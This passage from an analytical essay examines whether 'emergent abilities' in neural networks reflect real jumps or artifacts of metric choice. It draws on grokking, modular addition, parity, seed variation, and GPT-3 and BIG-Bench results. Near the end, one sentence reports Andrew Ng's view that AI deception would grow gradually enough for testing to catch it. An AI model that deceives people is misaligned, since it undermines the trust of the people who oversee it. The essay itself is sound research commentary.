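One could still forecast the jump from the weights. In the example, 1/w falls in a straight line from 1 at t = 0 to 0.5 at t = 0.5, and extending the line shows that it will reach zero at t = 1. The forecaster doesn't need to know the relevant bits in advance, because only their weights move. In ordinary training, with a limited number of examples at each step, the other weights also move a little, so the forecast would be less exact.

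### Modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Power and colleagues first reported grokking as a late jump in test accuracy on tasks of this kind. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, also examined the loss. They used addition modulo 113, where 100 + 50 is 37, and trained a one-layer Transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, then tested it on the rest.

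Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while test accuracy remained low and test loss high. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100% and test loss fell suddenly. These changes again occurred over training time. In Levi and colleagues' linear model, by contrast, most of the fall in test loss came well before test accuracy rose.

Nanda and colleagues analysed the network's weights and internal activity to find out what it had learned. The network represents each number as an angle and adds numbers by adding their angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network uses five such circles, each spacing successive numbers differently. When the researchers removed every part of the output that did not belong to these circles, the loss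 fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five circles made the loss much higher.

They used this knowledge to define two progress measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five circles contribute to the output. It falls as the general method improves.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing the five circles. It rises as the network comes to rely on the general method instead of memorised answers.

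During roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training data without using the five circles. Between about 1,400 and 9,400, restricted loss started to fall and excluded loss rose, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped only between about 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference from the memorised solution, which adds noise that spoils the general method's answers until the general method is strong enough to compete.

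The sudden fall in loss does not depend on overfitting. With enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply after a delay.

### Kernel machines that learn features

Grokking also occurs in systems that are not neural networks. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole et al., 2024) studied kernel machines, which make predictions by measuring how similar a new input is to each training example. An ordinary kernel machine uses a fixed measure of similarity, but the method in this paper adjusts the measure repeatedly. In each iteration, the method fits the training data exactly, determines which combinations of input features most affect the predictions, and gives those combinations more weight in the next iteration.

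Mallinar and colleagues tested addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Training loss was zero in every iteration, so it could not be used to track progress. Test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss stayed roughly constant for the first eight iterations, and then both improved sharply. The test loss was squared error averaged over 61 outputs, one for each possible answer, so averaging could have hidden steady progress on the correct output. They also measured the error on the correct output alone and found the same sharp fall.

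In a similar run with 59 numbers, test loss began to improve around the tenth iteration, and accuracy jumped to 100% a few iterations later. Measuring accuracy therefore delayed the visible change slightly but did not create the flat period that preceded it.

The table of weights that defines similarity changed gradually from the start. Once the method had learned addition, part of the table was striped, with equal values along each diagonal. This part had moved steadily closer to perfect stripes during the first ten iterations, before test loss had improved much. The stripes also appear to make the task learnable. Ordinary kernel machines, which cannot learn features, solved it once the researchers transformed their inputs with a random striped table.

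Mallinar and colleagues conclude that such transitions are not generally a mirage, because neither the usual hard metrics nor the usual soft ones predict them. However, their horizontal axis is the number of iterations, which corresponds to training time. They could not test model size because a kernel machine is equivalent to an infinitely wide network.

In their experiments on the amount of training data, test accuracy rose fairly sharply when the training set reached about 25% of all pairs, but test loss improved gradually as the set grew. So even for the same system and task, whether a jump survives a graded score can depend on which variable is changed.

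### Filling in a matrix

Modular arithmetic and parity have discrete answers, but Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, found a sudden fall in squared error on a task where the answers are continuous numbers. The network is given a table of numbers with some entries missing and has to fill them in. This is possible because the tables have low rank, meaning a few simple patterns generate them. In a rank-one table, every row is a multiple of the others. If the first row is 0.2, 0.4 and the second row starts with 0.3, the second row's next entry must be 0.6.

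The researchers used 7 by 7 tables of numbers with a rank of two and hid about 30% of the entries. They trained a four-layer Transformer for 50,000 steps, with new tables at each step. The loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly near step 15,000. This drop occurred over training time, and because the data were always new, it was not late generalisation after memorising.

During the plateau, the network copied the visible entries and filled in the missing ones with values close to 0. Its squared error on missing entries was 0.224 at step 4,000. Always guessing 0 would give 2/9, or about 0.222, because each entry is the sum of two products of random numbers between −1 and 1. By the end of training, the error on missing entries was about 0.013. Squared error has no cutoff, and the improvement consists of more accurate numbers.

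The network's representations of individual number values were already close to their final arrangement before the drop, but its representations of positions in the table formed clusters by column only afterward. The attention layers, which combine information from different entries, had almost no effect on the output at step 4,000 but were essential at the end of training.

Gopalani and colleagues also retrained one component at a time, keeping the others at their final values. The loss fell without a plateau when they retrained the representations of number values, but it plateaued and then dropped when they retrained either attention or the representations of positions. The sudden drop therefore seems to come mainly from learning where in the table to look. They did not find a measure for this part of the task that improves gradually throughout the plateau.

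### Averages that hide steps

A graded score can also make abrupt changes look gradual if it averages over many separate skills. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a dataset of 500 sparse parity problems. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, and 100 task bits. The control bit that is on determines which three task bits enter the parity.

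Problem number i appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.4, so the first makes up about 35% of the data, the tenth 1.4% and the hundredth 0.05%. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units and measured cross-entropy.

The loss on each individual problem stayed high and then fell abruptly. It fell at different times for different problems, roughly in order of their frequency, and the average loss over all 500 followed a smooth power law. The pattern was the same whether loss was plotted against training time, the amount of training data or the number of parameters.

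The average is smooth because of how often each problem appears. A network that guesses on every problem has a loss of 0.69. If it then learns the hundredth most common problem perfectly, its accuracy on that problem rises from 50% to 100%, but the average loss falls by only about 0.0004. After it has learned the 10 most common problems, 27% of the original loss remains, and after the 100 most common, 6%.

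In general, the loss that remains after learning the n most common skills falls roughly as n^(−a), where a is 0.4 here. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the total number of parameters N, so the loss falls roughly as N^(−a). Kaplan and colleagues found a power law of this form for language models, but here it arises entirely from separate jumps.

Later work on similar tasks supports the main point. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) also describes a sharp fall in loss for each parity problem, at an amount of data, parameters or training specific to that problem. In an experiment in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), the fall in the weighted total loss was 22.6 times broader than the fall on the median task. The exact exponents are less certain, because *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports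 that they depend partly on the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights) and do not quite match the predicted values.

Of these systems, the multitask parity networks come closest to a direct counterexample to the metric explanation, because their performance jumps with model size even under a soft metric. But the results across sizes were noisier than those across amounts of data, and training was fixed at 200,000 steps. Barak and colleagues found that wider networks learn a parity in fewer steps, up to a point. Some of the narrow networks might therefore have learned more problems with longer training, in which case part of the jump across sizes would be due to the limit on training time.

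A smooth average loss therefore cannot show that individual abilities improve smoothly. The toy result also does not prove that language models consist of separate skills that switch on one by one. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption probably their riskiest and note that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

### Variation between random seeds

Most plots of performance against model size include only one training run for each size. Runs of the same size can differ because each uses a random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small Transformers from hundreds of seeds for each size and found that some jumps across sizes come from this randomness.

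One task was to add long numbers, with the answer written backwards and hints marking the position of each digit. The models were trained on examples of up to 35 digits and tested on examples of 40 digits. The researchers plotted the results against model size, which they varied by changing either the number of layers or the width of each layer.

At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that did poorly. As models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from low to high at a certain size.

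Using one run per size can produce a jump even when the average score climbs evenly. Suppose a failed run scores 5% and a successful one scores 90%, and the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many runs climbs evenly from 13.5% to 81.5%. With only one run per size, there is a 57% chance that the plot shows a single clean jump from 5% to 90%, and where the jump falls varies between sets of runs. In most of the remaining cases, the score goes up and down between sizes.

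To check whether exact match had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The runs were still split, which is good evidence that the split is not due to a threshold. But worst-token loss, like exact match, gives no credit for the other digits, so a model that predicts all but one digit well can still have a high loss. An average over the digits might separate the groups less clearly.

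The gradual rise in the share of successful runs also had an exception. One-layer models failed on longer numbers at every width, although they were perfect at the training length. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers or, when the researchers varied width, at two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity the task requires. Models had to be larger still before most runs succeeded, so a plot with one run per size would probably put the threshold too high.

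These results partly support both sides. Individual models either learn the method or do not, and a continuous score does not remove that difference. But the size at which a particular series of models jumps depends partly on chance, while the probability of success can change much more regularly with size. Averaging over seeds helps forecast that probability, but it hides how few individual models score near the average.

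### Whether gradual hidden progress makes a jump unreal

Researchers disagree about how to describe a jump when an underlying progress measure changes gradually. Nanda and colleagues write that grokking results from the gradual strengthening of a general method and the later removal of memorised answers, rather than from a sudden shift. On this view, the network was improving all along but the test loss did not show it, much as a strict metric gives no credit for better digits in a sum that is still wrong.

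The opposite view is that the jump is real because the outputs change abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument depends on rescoring the same outputs, and edit distance measures how good an answer already is. A progress measure instead examines the weights or alters the network. During the plateau, the modular addition network scored poorly on new problems in both accuracy and loss, even though part of a working method already existed inside it.

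Standard training methods also adjust a network's weights in small steps, so some internal quantity will change gradually before almost any jump during training. If that were enough to make a jump unreal, hardly any jump during training could be real. This reasoning does not apply to model size, because a larger model is usually trained separately, not continued from a smaller one. Finding a measure that changes gradually across sizes would be more informative, since nothing about training guarantees it.

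In a post on Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak, a co-author of the parity study, writes that its results are similar to those of Schaeffer and colleagues, since both reveal gradual progress behind an abrupt curve. But he rejects the conclusion that all emergent abilities are a mirage.

Separating sharpness from unpredictability makes the disagreement easier to resolve. In parity, modular addition and matrix completion, performance jumps sharply under both hard and soft metrics. Whether the jump is also unpredictable depends on what an observer can measure beforehand. In the parity networks, an observer can measure the movement of the weights during training without knowing the answer, but computing the restricted and excluded losses for modular addition requires knowing which five circles the finished network will use.

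Mallinar and colleagues consider this need for hindsight typical. One of their measures compares the model's current state with its final state, and the other requires knowing that the stripes matter. For multiplication, the stripes are invisible until someone reorders the table using a result from number theory. On a less familiar task, researchers may not know what to look for.

Researchers could still use a measure found in one finished model to anticipate the jump in later training runs on the same task. But Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to find their measures, which apply only to small networks on one task. They also had no general way to tell how far a measure must move before performance changes, so they could not have predicted when the jump would happen even if they had seen a trend.

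## What the demonstrations prove and what they cannot

In each of their image experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues took networks that improve gradually with size, changed only the scoring rule, and got a curve that looks sharp. Gradual improvement combined with a hard metric is therefore enough to produce such a curve, so a sharp curve under a hard metric is, by itself, weak evidence that the models changed abruptly.

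The demonstrations show that the choice of metric can produce apparent emergence, but not that it is the cause in any particular language model. Suppose that two model families get the same exact-match scores on ten-digit answers, with 0.001, 0.03, 0.11, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 at six successive sizes. In the first family, accuracy per digit rises from 0.50 to 0.99 and errors are independent. In the second, each model either solves a problem completely or guesses all ten digits at random. The smallest model in the second family then gets only about 10% of its digits right, and the third gets about 20%, compared with 50% and 80% in the first family.

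The two exact-match plots are identical, so only someone with the models' answers could tell the families apart. Curves for language models are often published without those answers. Schaeffer and colleagues name PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla as models that were private when they did their analysis. The team knew that its own image networks improved gradually because it had trained them and measured them in other ways. A similar curve from a language model does not show that the model also improved gradually.

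### How much a sharp curve counts for

Bayes's rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the odds of a hypothesis:

odds after = odds before × P(sharp curve if abrupt) / P(sharp curve if gradual)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. To use invented numbers, suppose a researcher believes, before seeing any curve, that 20% of abilities come from an abrupt change in the models. Suppose also that an abrupt change produces a sharp curve 90% of the time. The researcher's conclusion from a sharp curve should then depend on how often gradual improvement produces one too.

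| Chance of a sharp curve if improvement is gradual | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an abrupt change after seeing the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 53% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 90% | 1 | 20% |

A researcher who moved from the first row to the third after reading about the image networks would go from thinking an abrupt change likely to thinking it unlikely, based on the same curve. But even in the last row the probability is 20%, the starting value, so the demonstrations can at most make a sharp curve worthless as evidence for an abrupt change, not turn it into evidence against one.

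Going below 20% requires a different observation, such as a soft score for the same outputs. Suppose that, among abilities with a sharp hard-metric curve, the soft score rises smoothly in 95% of the gradual cases and 20% of the abrupt ones. For the researcher in the third row, a smooth rise in the soft score would lower the probability of an abrupt change from 27% to 7%, and a jump would raise it to 86%. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends several more checks, each of which would have its own likelihood ratio: separating easy examples from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from the prompt, and looking for internal measures that change before the jump.

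The experiments also leave open which row of the table is right. They prove that the chance in the first column is above zero but don't estimate it, because the researchers picked cutoffs and group sizes that would produce a jump. With the usual metrics (accuracy for the two classification tasks and mean squared error for the autoencoders), all three curves were smooth. To estimate the chance, someone would have to take many tasks on which improvement is known to be gradual, score them with metrics that weren't chosen to produce a jump, and count the sharp curves.

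### Results that could not have failed

Once ordinary accuracy on the digits rose smoothly, the researchers could have calculated the "emergent" curves from p^K without further testing. A result that was certain in advance cannot support one hypothesis over another, because it is equally probable under both.

The results of the other two image experiments were less certain in advance. Errors on the Omniglot characters might have been so strongly correlated that the three-image curve hardly differed from the single-image one. The autoencoders' errors might have varied so much between photographs that no cutoff gave a sharp rise. The sharp curve is therefore evidence that their errors didn't vary that much, although the researchers don't say how many cutoffs they tried.

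None of the three outcomes depended on how language models behave. If every reported ability of GPT-3 had come from an abrupt change inside the model, the image networks would still have produced the same curves. Rescoring GPT-3's own answers was a riskier test of the metric explanation, because edit distance could have jumped too.

A result that was certain in advance may still be useful to people who had not worked it out. In a letter titled *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng explains the paper with a "combination lock" that opens only if a model gets ten independent digits right. The lock has the same all-or-nothing scoring as the digit experiment, and it makes the point just as well without a network.

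### A resemblance judged by eye

Schaeffer and colleagues call the match between their curves and the published ones qualitative, and they did not measure it.

The paired plots are about equally wide but cover very different ranges of model size. The published curve for Periodic Elements covers a 10,000-fold range, while the autoencoder curve beside it covers a 100-fold range. A rise that spans half the plot's width therefore represents a 100-fold increase in size for the language models, a tenfold increase for the autoencoders, and only about a threefold increase on the LeNet plot. Two curves can look equally steep even when one rises much faster with size than the other.

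Matching a shape is also easy when the person doing it can choose the group size, the cutoff and the range of networks. For example, slides from a Stanford reading group on the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate a very abrupt curve using the formula for the all-or-nothing score with an exponent of 10. If the horizontal axis is the natural logarithm of model size, each doubling in size divides the loss by about 1,000. In the scaling laws for average text, a doubling lowers the loss by less than 10%.

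Processes other than the choice of metric can produce curves of the same shape. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a proposal by Ethan Caballero and colleagues that performance follows a power law with one or more breaks, where the rate of improvement changes. On that view, some emergent abilities are real. With only four or five model sizes on a plot, a broken power law may fit about as well as a single power law scored with an all-or-nothing metric. A more demanding test would measure accuracy per digit, use it to calculate the all-or-nothing curve without fitting any more parameters, and check whether the observed scores match that curve within the margin of error.

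### Unpredictable to whom

Schaeffer and colleagues call the rise in the digit scores "seemingly unpredictable" and, in the caption to the autoencoder plot, call the rise there "unpredictable". Either rise would surprise only someone who extrapolated from the hard scores and ignored the known rule that produces them.

Suppose six networks have ordinary accuracies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. On a test of 1,000 groups of ten digits, the first four would get about 0, 0, 0 and 1 group right. Extending those scores suggests that the next two networks will also fail. A forecaster who instead extends the accuracies by about 0.15 per step expects 0.65 and 0.80. Raising these to the tenth power predicts that the networks will get 0.01 and 0.11 of the groups right. The true fractions are 0.03 and 0.35.

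The second forecast puts the rise in the right place but predicts less than a third of its height. The hard metric magnifies errors in the forecast. Near an accuracy of 0.9, a change of one percentage point in accuracy changes the ten-digit score by nearly four points, while near 0.5 it changes the score by only 0.02 of a point. Knowing the formula makes the rise predictable in principle, but a precise forecast requires knowing the accuracies very precisely, especially where the curve is steep.

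In an online discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, one commenter pointed out that anyone can straighten a steadily rising curve in hindsight by choosing a suitable scale. This helps with forecasting only if the scale is known beforehand. The objection doesn't apply to the digit experiment, because p^10 is known before anyone trains a network, but it does apply to a language-model task unless someone can write down the corresponding formula in advance.

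### The emergence score

The emergence score measures how sharply performance changes with model size. It is the range of the scores divided by the square root of the median squared difference between consecutive scores, and it is negative if the highest score comes at a smaller size than the lowest. Schaeffer and colleagues used it to search BIG-Bench and found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. They note that the score only suggests emergence, so they also checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, which involved 4 of the 39 metrics.

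For the six networks above, the steps in ordinary accuracy are 0.10, 0.15, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.20. The median step is 0.15 and the range is 0.8, so the emergence score is 0.8/0.15, or 5.3. Accuracy that rose in a straight line across six sizes would score 5. When the same networks have to get ten digits right, the range shrinks to 0.35, but the median step shrinks much more, to 0.00095, so the emergence score rises to about 367.

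The second row below applies the same two metrics to networks that start out more accurate. The third combines the two sets.

| Ordinary accuracy at successive sizes | Straight line | Ordinary accuracy | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 5 | 5.3 | 367 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 | 5 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 | 8 | 8.9 | 15 |

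In the second row, the ten-digit score rises from 0.001 to 0.90, far more than in the first row, yet its emergence score is about a hundred times smaller. By this measure, the ten-digit score is less emergent than ordinary accuracy. Its emergence score is close to the minimum. With six sizes and a curve that never falls, that minimum is 3, because at least three of the five steps are at least as large as the median step.

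All three rows use the same metric and differ only in the observed range. The emergence score is high when most plotted models fall on the flat part of the curve and low when most fall on the slope. Two research groups with different budgets could therefore study the same kind of model on the same task and reach opposite conclusions about emergence.

Another weakness of the formula is that it uses model sizes only to order the scores, so a twofold increase in size and a 26-fold increase both count as one step. It can also fail on small tests. With 100 groups of ten digits, the first four networks in the first row would all score zero about nine times out of ten. Three of the five steps would then be zero, so the median step would be zero and the formula would divide by zero.

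Chance also affects the shape of the curve. Zhao and colleagues calculated the same quantity, called breakthroughness in BIG-Bench, for small Transformers that learned to count. They trained 250 models at each size on sequences of up to 30 items and tested them on sequences of 60. With the same data and settings, some random seeds gave a curve with a clear breakthrough and others gave a nearly straight line. The same seed produces unrelated starting weights at different model sizes, so each curve is in effect a random choice of one run per size.

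### Which metric matters

Wei accepts that some tasks that look emergent under exact match improve smoothly under another metric. He argues that this doesn't make emergence less important, because exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks a model for 15 + 23 wants 38. While 37 may be closer than −2.591, he sees little use in giving it partial credit and considers any rule for doing so arbitrary. He adds that benchmarks steer research, so they should measure the behaviour people care about.

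Soft metrics differ in which wrong answers they score as close. If each digit is one token, 37 and 98 both have an edit distance of 1 from 38, although 98 is off by 60. If the right answer is 100, an answer of 99 is off by 1 but has an edit distance of 3.

The Brier score has a similar problem when a question has more than two options, as *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* points out, because it then depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong ones. Suppose a question has four options and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.4. If each wrong option gets 0.2, the sum of squared errors is 0.48 and the answer is right under multiple-choice grade. If a single wrong option gets the remaining 0.6, the sum is 0.72 and the answer is wrong. The paper proposes a version that treats all the wrong options as one, which gives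 both cases the same score even though their multiple-choice grades differ.

Another commenter in the online discussion was suspicious of the soft metrics because sceptics chose edit distance after seeing a jump, to explain it away, whereas benchmark designers chose accuracy before anyone knew what the curves would look like. Someone replied that partial credit is an obvious idea, and that teachers and researchers may avoid it mainly because it is more work. They proposed checking whether edit distance and the Brier score keep showing gradual progress on new benchmarks, as they should if they were not chosen to fit the existing results. The suspicion is weak for the Brier score anyway, since BIG-Bench already included it.

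However, a soft metric doesn't have to measure what people care about if it can be used to forecast it. Wei agrees that a smooth surrogate metric would be very significant if it predicted the hard one, but writes that he had seen no substantial evidence of this for exact match or multiple choice. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that continuous metrics are "probably better" for forecasts. The dispute is narrower than its tone suggests, because both sides would accept a successful forecast as the test.

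A forecast must extend the soft metric to larger models and then convert the result into a score on the task. A third commenter doubted the second step, saying that he did not know at what level of perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) a model could rewrite a large program on its own. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise focuses on what a metric's values mean for mastery of the task rather than on whether the metric is continuous. On a two-option question, for example, an improvement in the Brier score from 0.30 to 0.26 still leaves a model behind one that gives both options equal probability, which gets 0.25.

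Recent work on language models suggests that the choice of soft metric matters for forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that most earlier fits, which used general loss or the amount of computation, failed to extrapolate reliably. When it used measurements from the first 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, a task-specific metric did better than general loss or computation. This forecast was along one model's training, not across model sizes. Forecasting may not require a soft metric, since *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) forecasts benchmark scores directly from training computation, though it allows that some jumps may be true breaks in the trend.

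### Unrelated digits and dependent steps

Windows on Theory gives a different reason for taking hard metrics seriously. In a long chain of reasoning, one wrong step can ruin everything after it. Misreading one handwritten digit in a group, however, has no effect on reading the next.

This difference matters less than one might expect for the all-or-nothing score. Suppose a model gets each of ten steps right with probability p as long as all the earlier steps were right. The chance of getting all ten right is p^10, as with the digits. What happens after the first mistake doesn't affect the score, because the answer has already failed.

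The difference appears in the soft score. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong, the expected share of correct steps is

(p + p² + … + p^10)/10

| Chance of getting one step right (p) | All ten right | Share right, unrelated digits | Share right, dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
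| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

When each step depends on earlier ones, partial credit still reveals progress earlier than all-or-nothing scoring, but it misses much of it. A model that gets 70% of individual steps right earns credit for only 23% of them. To measure the 70%, an evaluator would have to test each step separately and supply the correct earlier steps each time. The digit experiment therefore makes the underlying progress look easier to detect than it would be in a chain of reasoning.

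Evaluators can score each step only if they know the steps in advance, and for many real tasks, as Windows on Theory points out, they do not. The steps may also require different skills. Ten digits all require the same skill, but a proof or a computer program may depend on one step that smaller models cannot do at all, and the score for the whole task would then depend on whether a model can do that step.

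If a model gets 90% of steps right at first, then checks its work and fixes half of its mistakes, it ends up with 95% right, and its chance of completing ten steps rises from 35% to 60%. If the ability to check appeared at some model size, that would be a real change in the models, and a calculation based on first attempts would miss it.

### How the authors' claims changed

The paper has two main versions, with the same experiments but different conclusions. In the May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference that December, they wrote that it is "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities".

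Other passages changed in the same direction. The preprint presents the power law with breaks as a rival account, whereas the later version allows that "both explanations could be true", with some abilities appearing abruptly and others only seeming to because of the metric. The preprint briefly dismisses Michaud and colleagues' hypothesis that models learn separate skills, saying that it needs strong assumptions about the data, while the later version calls it very interesting and worth more study. Both versions say that language models may still have emergent abilities, but the later one moves this statement from the discussion to the start of a new limitations section.

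The revision kept some strong wording. The title is the same, and the caption to the main diagram still begins with the claim that the researcher's chosen metrics create emergent abilities. The caption now ends more cautiously, with the claim that metric choice can explain the observations without any fundamental change in the models, which is as much as the image experiments support.

Stanford HAI's article, published in the same month as the preprint, goes further than either version of the paper. It concludes that we don't need to worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks), and quotes Schaeffer as saying that if such a system emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't test this. They cover small image networks and a few narrow tasks, and their forecasts work because the researchers knew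 how each hard score depended on a soft one. The article also reports 29 metrics instead of 39 and wrongly describes the growth under the remaining metrics as linear.

In the same article, Schaeffer says there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". That phrase is closer to what emergence means in the study of complex systems, and *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) examines language models from that perspective. According to Berti and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that calling an ability emergent in this sense requires finding a simpler description of the network's internal workings that explains the behaviour without reference to the individual weights. The shape of a performance curve, whether smooth or sharp, has little bearing on whether such a description exists.

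Ng also expects harmful abilities such as deception to grow gradually, and believes that continued testing will leave plenty of time to notice them. His combination lock supports the first claim only if those abilities consist of parts that improve gradually. The second depends on what the testers measure. If they record only whether the lock opens, they will see success jump from 3% to 35% when accuracy per digit rises from 70% in one model to 90% in the next.

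## What language-model data add to the toy evidence

Researchers need a language model's own answers to find out whether the scoring rule caused the jumps in its scores. The tests published between 2022 and 2024 cover models such as GPT-3 and LaMDA, which are far weaker than those of 2026, but the tests still matter because the original claims of emergence were about the same models.

### GPT-3's arithmetic

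Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, with two solved examples before each problem. When the correct answer had four or five digits, exact-match scores showed the familiar jump across the models. Scored by edit distance, the same answers improved steadily with model size.

This test could have failed, because a sudden gain in ability can produce a jump in edit distance too. Suppose a model adds each column of a four-digit sum correctly but never carries. It would get about 7% of the sums exactly right, and its answers would be about two edits from the target on average. If the next larger model had suddenly learned to carry, the average edit distance would have dropped from about two to zero.

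The test is weakest between the two largest models. The four models have 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so more than half of the plot's logarithmic axis lies between the last two. An abrupt change within that gap would look the same on the plot as a gradual one.

A model's edit distance can also fall for reasons other than better arithmetic. The axis for GPT-3's edit distance runs to 6, although no target has more than five digits, which suggests that some answers were too long. A model that replaces a wrong seven-digit answer with a wrong five-digit one can reduce its distance by two. Some of the early improvement may therefore come from learning the format of an answer.

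GPT-3's edit distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of digits in the answer, while its accuracy fell geometrically. The geometric fall is evidence that GPT-3's errors on the digits of an answer are roughly independent, because nothing guaranteed it in advance, whereas the design of the digit experiment did.

The plots include answers of one to five digits, but the sum of two four-digit numbers always has four or five. The shorter answers must come from smaller numbers or from scoring only part of each answer, and the main text does not specify which. If the numbers were smaller, the problems were also easier, so the answers differed in more than length.

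All four GPT-3 models beat chance on larger tests. The image experiments also could not have shown this, because they contain no information about whether a published score of zero meant that a model had no ability.

### The count of metrics in BIG-Bench

The GPT-3 arithmetic results cover one model family and two tasks. The emergence claims on BIG-Bench cover many more, and more than 92% of the claims on Jason Wei's hand-made list involve one of two metrics, multiple-choice grade or exact match. That figure means little unless we know how often evaluators used those two metrics.

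Let s be the share of all evaluations that used one of the two. The rate of claims under these metrics, relative to the rate under all the others, is

relative rate = (0.92/s) / (0.08/(1 − s))

| Share of evaluations using the two metrics (s) | Relative rate of emergence claims |
|---|---|
| 5% | 220 |
| 50% | 11.5 |
| 80% | 2.9 |
| 92% | 1 |

In the last row, the two metrics are no more likely than any other to produce a claim. They are 2 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, or 5%, but the main text does not report their share of evaluations. That share is probably much higher than 5%, because these are the obvious ways to score a question with one right answer. Several of the other 37 metrics measure gender bias or fairness, so researchers would not use them to look for a sudden ability to solve a task.

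Schaeffer and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that BIG-Bench often scores the same task with several metrics, so the absence of jumps under the other metrics is informative. This argument holds only if someone examined those other scores for the same tasks. If Wei judged each task mainly by its usual metric, those metrics would dominate his list whatever caused the jumps.

### LaMDA under the Brier score

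Comparing metrics on the same tasks avoids the problem of unequal use. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with LaMDA, whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score. The experiments on handwritten digits and characters include no such comparison because both of their metrics were hard.

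The researchers chose the tasks because multiple-choice grade jumped on them. If chance contributed to some of those jumps, they would tend to look smaller under almost any second metric. One could check for this by starting from tasks on which the Brier score jumps and counting how often multiple-choice grade is smooth.

A Brier score can also improve when a model has learned nothing about the answers. Suppose a question has four options and the score sums the squared errors on all four. A model that gives 0.7 to a random option and 0.1 to each of the others has an average score of 1.02, while a model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. Both are guessing and would get 25% under multiple-choice grade. A smooth fall from 1.02 to 0.75 would therefore show only that the model had become less overconfident.

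### Tasks on which the loss itself bends

Cross-entropy has no cutoff and does not depend on which option ranks first, so a jump in cross-entropy is harder to attribute to the metric. Wei points to a BIG-Bench task in which models convert text into the International Phonetic Alphabet. As the models grow, their cross-entropy on this task has "a large kink" that breaks the earlier trend. On the modified arithmetic task, cross-entropy is only slightly smoother than the ordinary score.

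The 2023 hypothesis requires the error per token to fall smoothly, but on the phonetic task it apparently does not, so the metric cannot be the whole explanation there. Wei also plots several BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit, and they rise sharply at the same model size as the strict metric. If the strict metric were only making smooth progress look sudden, it should rise later than the lenient ones, as it does in the calculated example with five-token answers.

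This evidence is still limited. Wei judges the kink by eye from a few model sizes, and the curve does not show what changed in the models. The evidence is enough to refute the claim that soft metrics always remove a jump, but it does not show how often they fail to remove one.

Wei offers two further examples. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before answering, lowers the scores of small models and raises those of large ones. Two smooth curves that cross would produce this reversal, so it need not involve a jump. On some other tasks, scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply, and Wei doubts that any change of metric would make these curves smooth. If errors are independent, an all-or-nothing score cannot fall while accuracy per token rises. But multiple-choice accuracy can fall while the probability of the right answer rises, for reasons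 that later work made clearer.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

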